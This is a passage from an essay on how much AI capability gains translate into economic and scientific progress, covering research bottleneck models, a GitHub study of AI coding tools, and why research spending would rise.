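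Jones has some evidence that θ is low. A study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields estimated it at about −1 in the median field, although the study compared teams of people rather than machines. He also points out that his computer takes a minute to invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics hasn't sped up by nearly as much. He thinks AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, hasn't sped up drug design very much by itself either.

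However, the model takes the list of tasks as given. An AI that could predict an experiment's result reliably enough might make the experiment unnecessary, which would remove the bottleneck. Even a modest speed-up can matter over time. If AI raised yearly productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6%, about the 44% increase in the more restrictive case, living standards would grow nearly 50-fold in 150 years instead of about 15-fold.

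Hendrik Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulates an agent that tests one hypothesis after another. With probability β it picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses would help, its chance of choosing a useful one is β + (1 − β)r. When half of the hypotheses would help, an agent with β = 0.9 is 1.7 times as likely to choose a useful one as an agent with β = 0.1. When only one in a hundred would help, it is 8.3 times as likely, and the ratio between these two agents can never exceed 9.

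In the simulation, the better agent finished 1.8 times as fast when the remaining work was easy and 7.5 times as fast when three-quarters of the hypotheses were worthless. The better agent took about the same time in both cases (12 and 13 steps), but the other agent wasted more effort on bad ideas in the second. Waiting for tests set a minimum time that no amount of intelligence could reduce. An agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 9.4 units of time when each test took one unit and 902 when each took 100, although the two sets of problems also differed somewhat in other ways.

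A slight lead in intelligence helps even less in this model. If one agent has β = 0.55 and the other 0.5, the first can never be more than 1.1 times as fast. But this is a toy model, as Luuk acknowledges. It leaves out discoveries made by reasoning alone, and it doesn't let the more intelligent agent design better experiments, such as ones that rule out many hypotheses at once. Good scientists often do this, so the model probably understates what intelligence adds.

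### Much more code, slightly more software

Software development provides data on how much of a gain at one stage of work carries through to the final stage. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. The tools ranged from programs that complete a line of code to agents that carry out a whole task unsupervised.

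Together the tools increased the number of lines of code written about 17-fold. Commits (saved bundles of changes) rose by 180%. But developers worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work that people still had to do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a product for launch.

The comparison between 180% and 30% is slightly unfair. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't estimate an effect on releases for the unsupervised agents, because those agents can't release software. Excluding those agents, commits rose by 140%, still far more than 30%.

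Demirer and colleagues estimate from this pattern that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, so more of one does little to make up for a lack of the other. In Jones's notation that would be a θ of −3, a tighter bottleneck than his −1, though the two models divide up the work differently.

The gain shrank again when the software reached the public. More new apps appeared across four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The study also doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reviews other studies that suggest further drawbacks. One found that an early gain in speed came with a lasting increase in code complexity, and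 another found that open-source projects needed more coordination.

These results come from tools that help people with part of a job. A human-level system could also review code and manage releases, which might remove much of the bottleneck, but customers would still have limited time to use the apps.

### What decides how much a small lead is worth

The cases differ in a few features of the task.

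| Feature | A small lead is worth more when | A small lead is worth less when |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | the best competitor takes most of the reward | everyone earns roughly what they produce |
| Mistakes | a job has many steps and hidden mistakes ruin it | mistakes are already rare, cheap or easy to catch |
| Reach | copies of one system can serve every customer | customers need physical work, or a rival is nearly as good |
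| Other stages | AI does almost all of the work | people, experiments or customers set the pace |
| Unsolved problems | many valuable ones lie just beyond the best person | the remaining work is easy or far out of reach |

A slow stage of development can limit the public's benefit from better AI far more than it limits the benefit to the company using it. Imagine that two companies each need ten years to bring the same drug to market, three to find it and seven to test it in trials. If one has an AI that finds drugs twice as fast, its drug arrives after 8.5 years. Patients get the drug only a year and a half sooner, because the trials still take seven years. But if the first company to finish gets the patent, that year and a half may be worth the whole market.

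For the same reason, profits would be a poor guide to how far AI had moved beyond people. A company could make very large profits from a system that scored only slightly better than people on a test, and a system far better than people might add little to a task that people already did well.

### Why research effort would be unlikely to stay fixed

People would pay a lot for a small improvement if it were very valuable. AI Impacts gives the example of an imaginary gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel faster than 500 metres a second. If existing guns fire them at 100, manufacturers will spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach 500. Bullet speed may then jump, but value for money does not, because buyers pay for the extra research. AI Impacts thinks nuclear weapons may fit this pattern, since explosive power per unit of weight rose suddenly but cost-effectiveness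 did not obviously jump.

The argument assumes that people foresee the reward. If they don't, a valuable improvement could arrive after little research, but investors would then know about it and research effort would grow. Effort would fail to grow only if something prevented it, such as a law, a shortage of chips or researchers, or investors' belief that the next step wasn't worth the price. Restraint is especially difficult in contests, because a firm whose rival is 100 points ahead has a strong reason to spend more, and so does the rival, even if neither gains a lasting lead.

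Spending more on research doesn't speed up progress proportionally. On Forethought's assumptions, ten times as many researchers would only double the pace of software progress if computing power stayed the same. Buying more computing power as well would increase the pace further. Either way, AI could go from human level to far beyond it in much less time than the estimates for fixed research effort suggest, even if each further gain took as much research as those estimates assume.
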